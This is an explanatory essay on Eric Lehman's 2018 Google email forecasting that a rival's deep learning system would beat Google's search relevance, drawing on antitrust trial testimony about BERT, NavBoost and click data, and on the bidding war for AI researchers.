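# Competition between technology companies for deep learning talent, and whether a rival of the leader builds the decisive system

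## What did a Google engineer warn his colleagues about in 2018?

Technology companies compete to hire the fairly small number of people who can build deep learning systems, the kind of software behind modern translation, image recognition and chatbots. They do this partly out of fear that a market leader may lose its position to whoever first builds a much better system of this kind. Eric Lehman, an engineer who had worked on ranking search results throughout his time at Google, expressed that fear unusually frankly in an email to the leaders of the search organization on 26 December 2018. He wrote that in the near future a deep learning system would clearly outperform the relevance algorithms Google had accumulated over 20 years, and that another company might build it.

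The email became public as exhibit UPX0197 in the antitrust case that the US government and a group of states brought against Google in 2020. The exhibit is a reply to Lehman's email, *thought for the holidays* (2019), which his colleague Alexander Grushetsky sent on 3 January. It mixes Lehman's text with comments by Grushetsky and a third engineer, Matthew Gray, and the public version does not mark who wrote which lines. The US Department of Justice's list of trial exhibits, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, has it under Grushetsky's name. But Lehman wrote the paragraph about rival companies, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) correctly credited him when posting it on his blog.

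### The forecast and Lehman's own doubts

Lehman bet that the forecast was "nearly certain" to come true within five years and could come true within six months. He limited it to relevance, or whether a document and a query are about the same thing. He considered this the major task in web ranking and objective enough for machine learning to tackle, but he thought machine learning was much less suitable for many of the remaining tasks. His forecast was prompted by BERT, a language model that Google had published that autumn and that had just displaced nearly all earlier work on "web answers", the short answers Google places above its search results. One colleague replied that six months was a much better estimate than five years.

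He listed possible builders outside Google: Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu, its Russian counterpart Yandex, Amazon, Apple, "or even a startup". He cited the precedent of a small startup that had beaten Google's new machine translation system on benchmarks.

He doubted that deep learning could take over Google's search right away. Search relied on memorization systems far larger than any machine learning model of the time, and these held a great deal of seemingly crucial knowledge about language and the world. There were also "lots of performance challenges". He opposed going all in on deep learning at once, because Google would give up gains from traditional methods in the meantime, and he put the real takeover "at least a couple years out". That seems to conflict with the six-month figure, but he probably meant that figure for a model winning a comparison and the longer one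 for a model replacing the working system. He proposed that the search engineers and Google's researchers share a modest goal for 2019 of beating one of the existing systems with a deep model, so that the search engineers would drive the change rather than fall victim to it.

### Clicks, pretraining and BERT

Deep learning, which Lehman called "deep ML" (for machine learning), means using data to train neural networks that have many layers. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers that each transform the output of the one before. Training consists of feeding the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the right one, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the shape of the network and the examples, but they do not write the rules it follows.

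Google's older approach relied on its users, and Lehman explained why in his testimony (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Public Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 7 (Afternoon Session)*, 2023). The biggest problem in search is deciding whether a page is relevant to a query. People can tell by reading the page, but computers could not read, so Google showed pages to people and watched what they did. Click data, the records of which search results users chose, are evidence of which pages are good. If people click the third result more than the first, the engine should move it up, but rare queries attract too few clicks to learn from in this way (trial exhibit published by the US Department of Justice, 2023).

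The leader in search sees the most queries and so collects the most clicks. In a talk he drafted in 2017, Lehman had described this exchange with users as the source of Google's "magic" and the most effective way the company learned. In notes for another internal talk (Google, 2023), the speaker, who disclaimed any knowledge of finance, guessed that a huge amount of Google's business depended on using these logs in ranking.

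More clicks bring diminishing returns. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), Lehman testified the next morning that the chance of having seen a new query before grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of queries seen. On that model, each tenfold increase in past queries raises the chance by the same fixed amount, so a rival with a tenth of Google's history has a chance that is lower by that amount. That is a real handicap, but a much smaller one than the ten-to-one ratio suggests.

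Pretraining offered a way to train models without relying on clicks. It is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of raw text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the word fragments in a text at random, hid most of them, and trained a network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Given "my dog is" and a gap, the network might have to supply "hairy". Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the answers. They also trained the network to judge whether one sentence really followed another. The training text was 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia.

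A short second stage, fine-tuning, then adapts the model to a particular task with labeled examples. For web answers, the examples were pairs of queries and passages, each marked as relevant or not. The larger version of BERT had 24 layers and 340 million parameters, and its pretraining took four days on 64 of Google's own chips. Starting from the pretrained model, anyone could reproduce any result in the paper within about an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a computing unit that Google rents out. Devlin and colleagues released the code and the trained models.

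None of this required a search engine's logs, which startled Lehman. At a staff meeting in December 2016, he had suggested that a computer might someday understand a document from its content alone. In court he recalled this as "a little bit of a crazy idea at the time", because he had assumed that machines would need data on how people interacted with text to learn what it meant. Two years after the meeting, he concluded from BERT that learning from raw text could largely replace huge amounts of user feedback.

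### The argument, step by step

Lehman's reasoning, which he gave informally in a holiday email, divides fairly naturally into three premises and a conclusion. Each raises a question that evidence since 2018 can help answer.

1. Deep learning will outperform the methods that the incumbent has accumulated. The test is how, and how far, deep learning can erase an established firm's advantage.
2. A deep learning system needs little of the data that only the incumbent has. This is part of the same question, since private data is often the advantage at issue.
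3. Other companies can get the people, the methods and the compute, which is the processing power used to train and run models. Here it matters what companies achieve by bidding for researchers, and how long a lead lasts before rivals catch up.
4. Therefore a rival may build the better system first. OpenAI's overtaking of Google is one test of this, and the fate of the other companies on Lehman's list is another.

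Lehman gave reasons for the claims about performance and data. He mostly assumed that others could get the people, methods and compute. He named companies but explained what would enable them to do so only for the translation startup. BERT gives his argument some support, since its code and the kind of text it learned from were public.

A Google document from September 2019, kept in Lehman's files, gives some evidence against this. It contained talking points for a presentation to "Sundar", presumably Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to the talking points, any competitor could use BERT, but Google's training data gave it "a nice head-start", and exploiting that data would take "multiple orders of magnitude more hardware". When the judge asked what "training data" meant here, Lehman said he thought it meant a bank of questions and passages that paid workers had rated over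 some years, not clicks. So the premise about data still holds for clicks, but Google also had private rated data that a rival would have to spend time and money to match.

Compute is the weaker point. Training BERT took four days on 64 chips, which many companies could afford in 2018. By 2021 Google had MUM, a successor that learned from internet text without any click data and did about a thousand times as much computation per unit of text as BERT. If better systems keep needing similar increases, fewer companies will be able to afford to build them, even if they know how.

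The conclusion that a rival "may build it first" is about as strong as the premises can support. They remove a handicap from the rivals but don't give any of them an edge over Google, which had invented BERT.

### Two senses of "decisive"

A decisive system is one good enough to settle a contest. In the weak sense, the contest is for one market, which a far better search engine might win. The strong sense covers the contest with all rivals, and is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and adds that it depends on circumstances, since a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

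Lehman was talking about search relevance, not control of the world. His claim was narrower than even the weak sense, because better relevance alone does not win the search market. The next witness, Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that his company licensed its web links from Microsoft's Bing because it could not afford its own index and because the links came with the advertising that funds a search engine. A startup with a better relevance model would still need both an index and advertising.

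Lehman did testify that by the time he left Google the implications looked "staggering", for the world at large as well as for search. He was describing the technology's effects, not one company's control over them. His argument also doesn't easily extend to the strong sense of "decisive". If other companies can get the people, methods and compute, a rival can overtake Google, but another company can overtake that rival for the same reason. Showing that one company's lead could become decisive in the strong sense therefore requires a separate argument.

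### Lehman's verdict in 2023

The government called Lehman as a witness in September 2023. He had left Google the previous November, after just over 17 years, and was a stay-at-home father. He still had ties to Google that could have biased his testimony. One of Google's lawyers, Kenneth Smurzynski, represented him, and his wife worked at Google-owned YouTube and received Google stock.

On 21 September, Smurzynski had Lehman read out the paragraph about rival builders and asked for his present view. Lehman answered that large language models were now everywhere and that people could download them and run them on a large PC. He said almost every major technology company in the United States had developed such systems, as had many abroad and "a notable startup like OpenAI". He thought his prediction had "largely come to pass".

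Lehman's testimony suited Google. The government argued that Google's deals to be the default search engine on browsers and phones deprived its rivals of the user data they needed to compete. If a model can learn relevance from text alone, rivals need that data much less. Google's lawyers made this argument in *Defendant's Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), where they quoted Lehman's forecast and wrote that by late 2018 its truth "had become clear", though Lehman had called it a bet. His interests and Google's are a reason for some caution about the testimony, but hardly about the email, which he wrote well before the government sued.

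Lehman was answering only a question about where such systems had appeared. He was plainly right about that, but he did not testify that anyone had beaten Google at search relevance. In the same filing, submitted after his five years had passed, Google's lawyers called its search engine "indisputably" the best. Such systems also hadn't fully taken over search inside Google. When MUM launched, the company still ran older ranking systems alongside it, including NavBoost, which stores the pages users clicked for each query.

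In court, the government's lawyer read Lehman a passage from the exhibit, according to which NavBoost alone probably did more for clicks than the rest of ranking combined, and asked whether he had written it. Lehman said he had not and that he believed Grushetsky had. The authorship matters because, coming from Lehman, the passage would look like an admission that user data outweighed everything else. He accepted the part about clicks as true but misleading. NavBoost promotes pages that attracted clicks in the past, so a test that counts clicks will favor it almost automatically, even when people click on poor results.

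Shortly before the NavBoost exchange, Judge Amit Mehta also asked Lehman to look five or ten years ahead. Lehman guessed that search engines would come to rely largely on deep learning, with a much smaller role for user data in matters such as popularity. A model can identify many relevant pages about toothpaste, but learning which toothpaste people prefer may still require clicks.

Later evidence in the case suggests that he was right about language but perhaps slightly underestimated the value of clicks in search. The US Department of Justice quoted testimony from the 2025 hearing on remedies by Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, who said that OpenAI needed no help with its language model but that its search product could benefit from click-and-query data. Mehta gave weight to both points. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, explaining, as MLex reported,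 that "GenAI changed the course of this case". But the remedies that the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described that December required Google to share certain user data.

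## How can deep learning erase an established firm's advantage?

A firm that has long led a market usually has things that newcomers lack, such as customer data, refined methods and staff who remember what failed. Deep learning can make these worthless by reaching the same result another way. Web search is an unusually well-documented case, because Google's engineers had to explain their system in court. Lehman testified that he had always thought Google's big advantage came from its many years of concentrating on search, which had produced a deep body of theory and practice and many instructive mistakes. He called this "our treasure chest". BERT, a deep learning model, then outperformed everything Google had accumulated in one area of search.

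### How Google ranked pages before BERT

Google's software crawls the web by following links from page to page, and builds an index of which words occur on which pages. When someone enters a query, one component adds synonyms and likely variants to it. Pandu Nayak, who had been Lehman's supervisor, demonstrated this to an expert witness, James Allan, by searching for "james allan umass". According to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), the software expanded "umass" to University of Massachusetts, recognized James as a first name and allowed for the spelling "Allen".

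Core algorithms then narrow the matching pages to several hundred and give each a first score, according to *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, a summary of Nayak's trial testimony. Google's traditional scoring was in the style of Okapi BM25, a standard formula that gives a page points for each query word it contains. Rare words earn more than common ones, and each repetition adds less than the one before. The formula also lowers the scores of long pages, because they contain more words of every kind. It doesn't account for meaning, so a page gets the same score for "flights from Boston to Denver" as for "flights from Denver to Boston", since both queries contain the same words.

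Engineers improved on this with more than 100 signals, or pieces of evidence about a page and how well it fits a query. In the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Hyung-Jin Kim named three as fundamental: anchors (links from other pages), the body (the words on the page) and clicks (how long past users stayed before returning to the results). Google's engineers made most signals largely by hand. They examined page content, clicks and the scores of paid raters, fitted a curve that turned a raw measurement into points, and worked out the thresholds. Kim defended this laborious method by saying that engineers know what to fix when something breaks. He considered that a big advantage over Microsoft's Bing, where machine learning had produced complex functions that were hard to repair.

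NavBoost, Google's memory of clicks, was simpler. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025) quotes Lehman's testimony, which described it as "just a big table". The table holds the number of clicks each page received for each query over the past 13 months. When someone repeats a query, NavBoost raises the pages that earlier users chose. Suppose one person clicked one result, two people in the United States clicked another, and the next person to ask is in Australia. Three clicks are little evidence, so NavBoost alters the scores only slightly, but it alters them a lot for a query with thousands of clicks. The table can't help with a query that nobody has typed before, so most of Google's effort on clicks over 10 or 15 years went into systems that find patterns in clicks and extend them to similar cases.

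Lehman called this reliance on people's reactions reading "by proxy". He gave the example of a search about cats, for which a good page might use the word "kitten" and never "cat". In the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), the government's lawyer took him through slides comparing two sources from which software might learn that the words are related. Google had about a million scores from paid raters, but too few of the rated queries would mention cats. It also had about 100 billion clicks, many of them from people who had searched for cats and chosen pages about kittens. Clicks therefore showed which pages were popular and also gave the software facts about language that it could not get by reading.

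The proxy was imperfect because people click after seeing a short preview, before reading the page. Those who return quickly may be disappointed, or they may have found what they wanted, such as a phone number.

### How far more clicks help

According to Lehman's testimony, this data has diminishing returns, which limits how much it can protect a leader. Suppose, for illustration, that a search engine with 1 billion past queries has seen 50% of the queries that arrive, and that each tenfold increase in past queries adds 8 percentage points. Coverage is then 50 + 8 log₁₀ N percent, where N is the number of past queries in billions.

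| Past queries on record | Incoming queries seen before | Extra queries needed for the last 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | – |
| 10 billion | 58% | 9 billion |
| 100 billion | 66% | 90 billion |
| 1 trillion | 74% | 900 billion |

Going from 66% to 74% takes 100 times as many queries as going from 50% to 58%. A rival with a tenth of the leader's query history is 8 points behind, whatever the leader's size.

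The real gap between Google and Bing is more than tenfold. In a September 2025 opinion quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, Judge Mehta equated 13 months of Google's user data with over 17 years of Bing's. That ratio of about 16 to 1 is worth just under 10 points on the invented curve.

Coverage probably understates the leader's benefit, though, because one earlier sighting of a query gives NavBoost very little to work with, and the leader will typically have many more clicks on queries that both engines have seen. But Google also discards old data, so NavBoost's advantage depends on how many people have searched in the past 13 months, not on how long Google has existed. A rival that somehow won Google's users would match its click data in little more than a year.

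### Learning language from hidden words

BERT learned facts like the one about kittens by guessing hidden words in ordinary text. In the sentence "The vet said the ___ was too young to leave its mother," "kitten" and "puppy" are better guesses than "invoice." Over many such sentences, the network learns to represent "cat" and "kitten" by similar lists of numbers because the two words appear near similar words, so it doesn't need records of people searching for "cat" and clicking on results about kittens.

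The network also has to use word order, because the words around a gap often don't show what fits unless they are read in sequence. That gives it some ability to do what BM25 cannot. Picking 15% of BERT's 3.3 billion training words yields roughly 500 million examples in one pass. This is far fewer than 100 billion clicks, but most importantly, a rival can get the text. Each example also records the word a writer chose in context, whereas a click may mean several things.

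Google first applied BERT to web answers, on which dozens of its engineers had worked for roughly a decade. Just before Christmas 2018, they found that it beat all their existing systems combined by a large margin. In Google's *Bullet-points for presentation to Sundar*, staff reported a "huge" increase in coverage at constant precision, meaning the system could answer many more queries without getting a larger share of its answers wrong. The exact figure is redacted in the public version. Staff also expected the gain to set Google's voice assistant apart from Amazon's Alexa.

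This is strong evidence that deep learning can make a decade of engineering obsolete, but weaker evidence that it can replace click data. Lehman testified that clicks were not very useful for web answers, because someone who finds the answer at the top of the page has no reason to click. BERT could therefore outperform the engineers' work on web answers without replacing much click data. Lehman regarded web answers as a "junior version" of web search, since the software has to judge a short passage rather than a whole page. For the harder task of ranking pages, Google added a BERT-based signal, DeepRank, and kept the older signals.

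BERT still needed a bank of labeled examples for each task. With MUM, which Google completed in 2021, the company's engineers could set a new task by writing two or three worked examples into the input, followed by the new case, a method called few-shot learning. Few-shot learning threatened another part of Google's advantage, the bank of rated passages that, by Lehman's account, its staff had counted on for a head start with BERT.

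Lehman also described how quickly models improved on reading tests. BERT did so well on GLUE, a shared set of language tests, that GLUE's makers wrote a harder set, SuperGLUE, on which BERT scored only about 60. Within about a year, T5, another Google model, had essentially reached human level. MUM was a much larger version of T5 and learned without user data. The number of search teams using MUM was growing fast in July 2021 and was higher still when Lehman left Google in November 2022.

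But understanding a page is only part of running a search engine. MUM was expensive to run, and it needed so much computation that speed was a problem. Pretrained models also initially lack information about anything that happened after their training. When COVID appeared, many of Google's systems had no synonyms for the word, while the old word-matching techniques still found pages that contained it. Lehman told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that this was a good reason to keep the old techniques.

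### The translation precedent

Machine translation had gone through the same change two years before BERT. Google's older system divided a sentence into short phrases, looked up likely translations in tables compiled from existing translations, and assembled the pieces. In September 2016 Google began to replace it with a neural network that processed the whole sentence. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported that, in human evaluations of isolated simple sentences, the network made an average of 60% fewer translation errors than the phrase-based system. Google's own switch to the network removed most of the value of its phrase tables and of the skill of tuning them.

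Lehman did not name the small startup that then beat Google on benchmarks. DeepL, a company in Cologne, Germany, is a likely candidate. It launched its translator in August 2017, between Google's switch and Lehman's email, and said professional translators in blind tests preferred its output to its competitors' by about three to one.

The published scores use BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human translation. From English to German, Google's 2016 system scored 26.3 at best, and the Transformer, the network design Google researchers published in 2017, scored 28.4. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2018) listed DeepL at 33.3. From English to French, Google's 2016 system scored 41.2 and DeepL 45.9.

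The comparison isn't entirely fair to Google, because its researchers had trained on the benchmark's standard data, while DeepL had its own collection. The company had run Linguee, a search engine for translated sentences, since 2009, and one of its founders was a former Google researcher. So if DeepL was the startup Lehman meant, his precedent supports only part of his argument. A small firm did beat the leader soon after the technology changed, but it already had years of private data and some experience from Google. It also didn't take over the whole translation market. DeepL started with seven languages, when Google offered more than 100.

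### Competence-destroying change

In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson traced the cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980. They called a major technical breakthrough competence-enhancing if it built on what established firms already knew, and competence-destroying if it required skills those firms lacked and made their old ones obsolete. They found that new firms tended to introduce the competence-destroying breakthroughs, and established firms the competence-enhancing ones.

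Google fits this pattern only in part. BERT made the skills of the engineers who wrote rules for web answers obsolete, but Google's own researchers built it with the web answers team. The company also had the chips, crawled text and research staff that deep learning needs. BERT was therefore competence-destroying for those engineers and competence-enhancing for another group inside Google. Lehman's worry about falling victim to the change was probably about his own department.

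In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark gave a subtler explanation of why established firms fail. They studied makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, an industry in which leaders repeatedly lost their position when a new generation of equipment arrived. The losers often understood every component, but the new machines changed how the components worked together. The firms' departments, habits of communication and sense of which problems mattered were still based on the old arrangement. For example, when Canon brought out a better machine, engineers at Kasper Instruments, an earlier leader, examined it and concluded that it was a copy of their own.

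Google's ranking had this sort of architecture, with separate signals that engineers could inspect and adjust one by one. A single network trained end to end has no such parts. In the email thread filed under Grushetsky's name, a colleague replying to Lehman asked why the search engineers so often preferred their own "artisinal" systems when Google's advertising side already used something close to an end-to-end deep model. The colleague listed what the engineers would miss with such a model: narrow changes with predictable effects, warning of likely errors, and some independence from metrics. The colleague also asked how to discuss this future with the ranking engineers without crushing their morale.

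Google compromised by fitting the new models into the old structure. Nayak told Allan that engineers could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining the two kinds gave better results. From Henderson and Clark's work, one would expect an incumbent to compromise this way, and to run into trouble if a different design turns out to be best. By January 2025, according to Nayak, Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with a larger role for language models. Google had kept its lead in search in the meantime, so the compromise does not seem to have hurt it much there.

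### The data that Google still uses

Google kept learning from its users after BERT. In a talk that Lehman wrote in 2020 for the team that records user activity, he called learning from logs "the main mechanism behind ranking" and said this included the most advanced machine learning systems. In court he asked the lawyers to remember that he was trying to cheer up a team stuck at home during the pandemic. He added that an important later system had used no user data, a description that fits MUM. Even so, he wrote the talk more than a year after his email, and its plain meaning is that Google still needed the logs after BERT.

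RankEmbed, one of Google's main signals based on language models, combines the two kinds of learning. It turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, then scores the match by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the products. Pages close to the query in meaning score well even if they use different words. Nayak said that Google had trained RankEmbed on a sample from one month of search data. A later version, RankEmbed BERT, used human raters' scores and 70 days of search logs, according to posts that Search Engine Roundtable (2025) collected about the September 2025 ruling. RankEmbed is very fast and does well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones.

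Deep learning has reduced the amount of user data Google needs for some tasks, but not to zero. Nayak said that its machine learning models were using less and less user data, such as 90 or 60 days' worth, but that Google would use more wherever that improved the product. NavBoost still used 13 months of data. In February 2025, Kim described almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank as hand-crafted, and clicks as part of the basic measure of relevance. That was over a year after the five years in Lehman's forecast had ended. If he meant that deep models would replace Google's old relevance algorithms, the forecast had not come true by then.

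Deep learning can also erode an incumbent's advantage through distillation, which does not depend on raw text. A developer trains one model to imitate the output of another system. Nayak thought that even a few hundred pairs of queries and results would let a competitor approximate some of Google's signals and begin to recreate its search. Kim thought that a competitor could use click and query logs to work out the curves and thresholds that Google's engineers had spent years on. Both were speaking to Allan, with Google's lawyers present, while the company was fighting an order to share its data, so they had a reason to make copying sound easy. Still, their argument implies that the logs would be very useful to a rival, which is hard to reconcile with Google's position that text had largely made such data unnecessary.

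### What the court found

In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements, as he recalled in his December 2025 opinion in the case. He found that user data improved quality at every stage of search, and that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, had not yet removed the need for that data. He thus accepted the government's view that Google's scale gave it an advantage in quality, despite the evidence of diminishing returns and the arrival of BERT and MUM.

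A year later he wrote that no witness at the 2023 trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, while the first witness at the 2025 hearing had made it a central subject. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* quotes the passage. According to AEI's *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*, he also noted that tens of millions of people used chatbots to find information they had previously sought through search.

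He also found no evidence that user data had made Google's chatbot answers better. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* quoted his conclusion that Google's Gemini app had no distinct advantage over other chatbots in factuality and other technical measures.

These findings are compatible because they concern different products. Clicks still help a search engine rank pages, but they had done little to help Google lead in chatbots, which can answer many of the same questions. Lehman had imagined a rival with a better way of judging relevance, whereas Mehta described a threat from a product that made ranked links less necessary. An incumbent can lose ground to such a product even while its search engine remains the best.

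However, Gemini does benefit somewhat, if indirectly, from Google's search users. It can base its answers on pages from FastSearch, a quick Google search service. According to Nayak, the quality of FastSearch demonstrates the quality of RankEmbed, which Google trained on search data. That may explain why data that gave Gemini no measurable lead could still be worth having for a company without a search engine.

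Mehta's remedies would test the data's value in practice. They took effect on 3 February 2026, but by May Google had not had to hand anything over, because an oversight committee had not yet settled the license terms, privacy safeguards and criteria for who counts as a competitor. In an appeal brief that month, Google asked the higher court to throw out the ruling, or at least to keep the data from generative AI companies such as OpenAI. It argued that they were already succeeding wildly without it, as MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported.

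The government defended the ruling in July and asked the appeals court to consider banning Google's payments for default placement as well (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). At a hearing on 30 October, Mehta was still worried about delays to the remedies (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The appeals court has scheduled oral arguments for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Until a rival with a good language model of its own receives the data, we have only expert opinion on how valuable the data would be to such a company.

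## Why do companies bid so high for deep learning researchers, and what does hiring them achieve?

A rival that can do without Google's click data still needs people who know how to train large models. Lehman mostly assumed that Google's competitors could find them, and they could, because researchers change employers often and American law does little to stop them. But hiring them became far more expensive. In early 2016 Facebook was paying one sought-after engineer about $800,000 a year. By 2025 its parent company, Meta, was offering some researchers more than $100 million for their first year.

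### What one researcher can be worth

Much of the skill of training a model is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and published papers do not convey. Researchers publish the design that worked but usually leave out the designs that failed, the early signs that training is going wrong, and which results from a small test model will hold for a model a thousand times larger. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), relatively few people have the experience to train and improve frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. People get that experience mainly by working on such models, and few companies can afford to train them, so the number of experienced people grows slowly.

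Experience is valuable partly because failed training runs are expensive. A developer tests ideas on small models, then commits thousands of chips to one large run that may last for months. A flaw in the data or settings can waste the whole run. Suppose a run costs $500 million and has a 20% chance of failing. Someone whose experience cuts that chance to 10% saves the company $50 million on average, before counting the delay. Mistakes cost far less in 2018, when BERT took only days to train.

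The other way a researcher creates value is by finding techniques that save compute. Suppose a company spends C a year on compute for training and research, and a new technique would save a fraction g of that. If a particular hire has probability p of finding the technique, and would find it T years before colleagues or competitors, the hire is worth roughly p × g × C × T. The table assumes a 2% saving, a one in four chance of finding the technique, and a one-year head start.

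| Yearly compute budget | Value of a 2% saving | Expected value of the hire |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $5 million |
| $20 billion | $400 million | $100 million |

The researcher is equally good in every row, and only the budget differs. I made up these numbers for illustration, but the largest budget is plausible.

Gizmodo reported that Meta's executives expected the company to spend between $66 billion and $72 billion in 2025, largely because of data centers and AI hiring.

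Nobody knows p or T in advance, though, and both are easy to overestimate. The right value of p is the hire's chance of success minus that of the next-best candidate, who may be nearly as good. T, the length of the head start, shrinks if colleagues leave and take the idea with them. If it falls from a year to six months, the researcher's value falls from $100 million to $50 million.

Competition determines how much of this value the researcher gets. If only one company could use the skill, it could pay an ordinary salary. With several bidders, pay rises toward what the second-highest bidder thinks the researcher is worth, and the winner is quite likely to be the company that overestimated that worth the most. Economists call this the winner's curse. High offers therefore reflect what companies expect from researchers, and are only weak evidence of what the researchers deliver.

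### From a hotel-room auction to OpenAI's first salaries

The first famous contest for deep learning researchers was an auction. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever showed that a deep network could recognize objects in photographs far better than earlier software. Baidu offered Hinton $12 million. He wondered whether he could get more, so on a lawyer's advice the three founded a company, DNNresearch, and put it up for sale. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) describes how Hinton ran the sale that December from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe.

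Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old startup in London, bid by email, according to an extract from Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Hinton accepted $44 million from Google, according to 3M's blog Inside Angle. That was nearly $15 million for each founder of a company with no product. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) announced the sale the following March. Two of the losing bidders, Microsoft and Baidu, were on Lehman's list of possible builders six years later.

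Other companies soon recruited the field's senior figures. In December 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to head a research center, and Amazon set up a machine learning lab under Ralf Herbrich, who had worked at Microsoft and Facebook. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind at a price above the range of earlier investments in the field, according to the blog Marginally Interesting (2014). In May 2014 Baidu made Andrew Ng its chief scientist. Ng had co-founded Google Brain, so Baidu gained someone who had already built a deep learning team at the leading company. He left Baidu in 2017. Technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times more than in 2010, according to figures from the data firm Quid in The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016).

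OpenAI began hiring deep learning researchers in late 2015, as a nonprofit. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include an email that Sam Altman sent his co-founder Elon Musk on 11 December, the day of the public launch, saying that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore other offers.

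On 21 February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, emailed Musk for advice on pay and listed what he had heard about the competition.

| Researcher | Employer or bidder | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000 in all, perhaps $300,000 after negotiation |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
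| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook (verbal offer) | About $1.25 million |
| Unnamed candidates | Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock |
| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000, plus stock in the startup investor Y Combinator |

Brockman probably got most of these figures from the candidates, who had a reason to quote high numbers. He thought Apple was "a bit desperate" and that nobody good was accepting its offers. Musk told him to offer more, because OpenAI would otherwise lose to DeepMind.

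Two days before Brockman's email, Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, wrote that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that massive computing clusters help but matter less. That view was reasonable when clusters were small. Since then, compute has grown, which has made good ideas more valuable because each one is now applied with much more compute, but has also made researchers more dependent on whoever owns the chips.

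### Non-competes, trade secrets and license-and-hire deals

Most of the leading American AI developers are based in California, which has refused to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements since 1872. These agreements forbid employees to join a competitor after they leave. Without them, a researcher can resign from OpenAI on a Friday and start at Meta on Monday. Employers try to keep people with stock grants that pay out over several years, and anyone who leaves forfeits whatever they have not yet received.

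Offering stock to keep staff works less well when a competitor can match the grant. The Pragmatic Engineer confirmed that Meta offered three engineers more than $1 million each in stock over four years to turn down Anthropic. Two refused, and the third accepted but left for Anthropic a month later, giving up the grant.

British courts do enforce non-competes if the terms are reasonable, and DeepMind's leadership is in London. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, decided in June 2026 to join Anthropic, a person familiar with the matter told Love, Mascarenhas and Metz that he would probably not start until 2027. A delay like that gives the old employer more time to profit from what the leaver knows, and makes the leaver less valuable to the new employer because some of that knowledge will be out of date.

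Trade secret law applies in California too, but it protects information, not a person's general skill. Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber in 2017 over thousands of files that it said an engineer had downloaded before leaving, and Uber settled for stock worth about $245 million. Apple is now suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. Downloaded files leave a trace, but it would be much harder for an employer to prove that someone had remembered which training settings failed, and that knowledge may be more valuable than the files.

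Large companies also hire a startup's leading staff all at once through license-and-hire deals, in which they license the startup's technology without buying the company. In 2024 Google did this with Character.AI, Microsoft with Inflection and Amazon with Adept, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies*.

Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, a chatbot startup. Google later paid about $2.7 billion, mainly to get him back, though much of the money went to the startup's investors rather than to him. He then co-led the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

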